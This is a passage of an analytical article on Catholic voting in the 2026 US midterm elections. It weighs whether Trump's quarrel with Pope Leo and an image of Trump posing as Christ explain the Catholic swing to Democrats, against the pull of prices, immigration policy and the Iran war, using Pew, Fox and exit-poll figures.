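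A Pew survey taken about a month before the vote had found a similar pattern. *Religious Groups Differ Widely in Their 2026 Midterm Preferences* (Smith, 2026) reported that white Catholics and white evangelicals were the only religious groups that still preferred Republicans. Among registered voters, white Catholics preferred Republicans by 50% to 32%, and Hispanic Catholics preferred Democrats by 59% to 19% (*Pew poll finds wide religious divide in 2026 House preferences*, 2026). Catholics overall leaned Democratic by three points, according to EWTN News' *Pew midterm poll* (2026), compared with eight points for all registered voters.

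Chesnut's April forecast was therefore the most accurate. White Catholics stayed Republican, though apparently by a smaller margin than in 2024, when about 61% of them voted for Trump. Hispanic Catholics voted heavily for Democrats.

### Why the quarrel does not explain the result

If Catholics shifted about as much as other voters, then whatever moved other voters can explain most of the Catholic shift. In Fox's surveys, the Democratic share rose from 44% to 50% among Catholics and from 68% to 78% among voters with no religion. Few voters with no religion can have changed their vote because Trump insulted the pope or posed as Christ.

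White evangelicals are a useful test of the image's effect because they disliked it in April almost as much as Catholics did, but had little reason to be offended on Leo's behalf. In November, 82% of them voted for Republican House candidates. In 2024, 79% had voted for Trump according to Fox's survey, and 82% according to the exit poll. Disliking the image evidently did not lead many of them to vote for Democrats.

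Some may have stayed at home instead. White evangelicals fell from 21% of voters in Fox's 2024 survey to 17% in 2026, and from 23% to 17% in the exit polls. Mesa points out that midterm voters usually differ from presidential-election voters, which may explain part of the drop. Nobody has shown that the image contributed to it.

The attack on Leo is harder to rule out because it was a specifically Catholic grievance, and Catholics did move while white evangelicals did not. But Catholics also switch parties more readily than white evangelicals, and far more of them are Hispanic. Hispanic voters in general turned sharply back towards Democrats, and Trump's immigration policy had directly affected many of them. Juan Miguel Alvarez, who runs a programme for young Catholic leaders at the University of Notre Dame, told Schlumpf that young Hispanics knew people whom the government had detained or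 deported, or who were afraid to go to church. He did not believe that Catholic leaders' comments much influenced how a typical young Hispanic person voted.

Catholics also had a more practical grievance in the week of the April image. Archbishop Thomas Wenski of Miami wrote on 15 April that the federal government had ended a relationship of more than 60 years with his archdiocese's Catholic Charities, which would have to close its services for unaccompanied migrant children within three months. A Catholic who lost patience with Trump that week might have been thinking of this, the attack on Leo, the image or the war.

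Prices are the simplest explanation for a swing this broad. In Pew's polling before the election, 87% of Catholic registered voters and 81% of white evangelicals said the economy was very important to their vote. In April, Burge had called the quarrel the biggest factor that would hurt Republicans among Catholics. But after the vote, in The Christian Century's *Catholics and ‘nones’ played key role in Democrats’ historic victory*, he said he did not think it had been "a religious election" and called it an "economic election, inflation election, a dissatisfaction with Trump election". He told Schlumpf that Catholics "are swayed by the same things that sway the average American".

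Vance blamed the Iran war for the Republican losses. Hale argued that this meant Leo had contributed to the result, because the pope had spent the year urging Americans to end the war and Catholics had listened. Leo may well have turned some Catholics against the war, but majorities of Catholics already opposed military action in polls taken before Trump attacked him, and the war was also unpopular with Americans who didn't follow the pope. The war also affected petrol prices, so voters could have been voting against both the war and the cost of living.

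Exit polls cannot separate these motives, because the published results show how Catholics voted but do not include a question about Leo or the image. The polls could miss a small effect, perhaps a point or two among Catholics, which might decide a very close race, but Fitzpatrick lost by five points. If Catholics cast a third of the votes in his district, about one in 12 of them would have had to switch from him to Harvie because of the quarrel to account for that margin, even though he had taken the pope's side.
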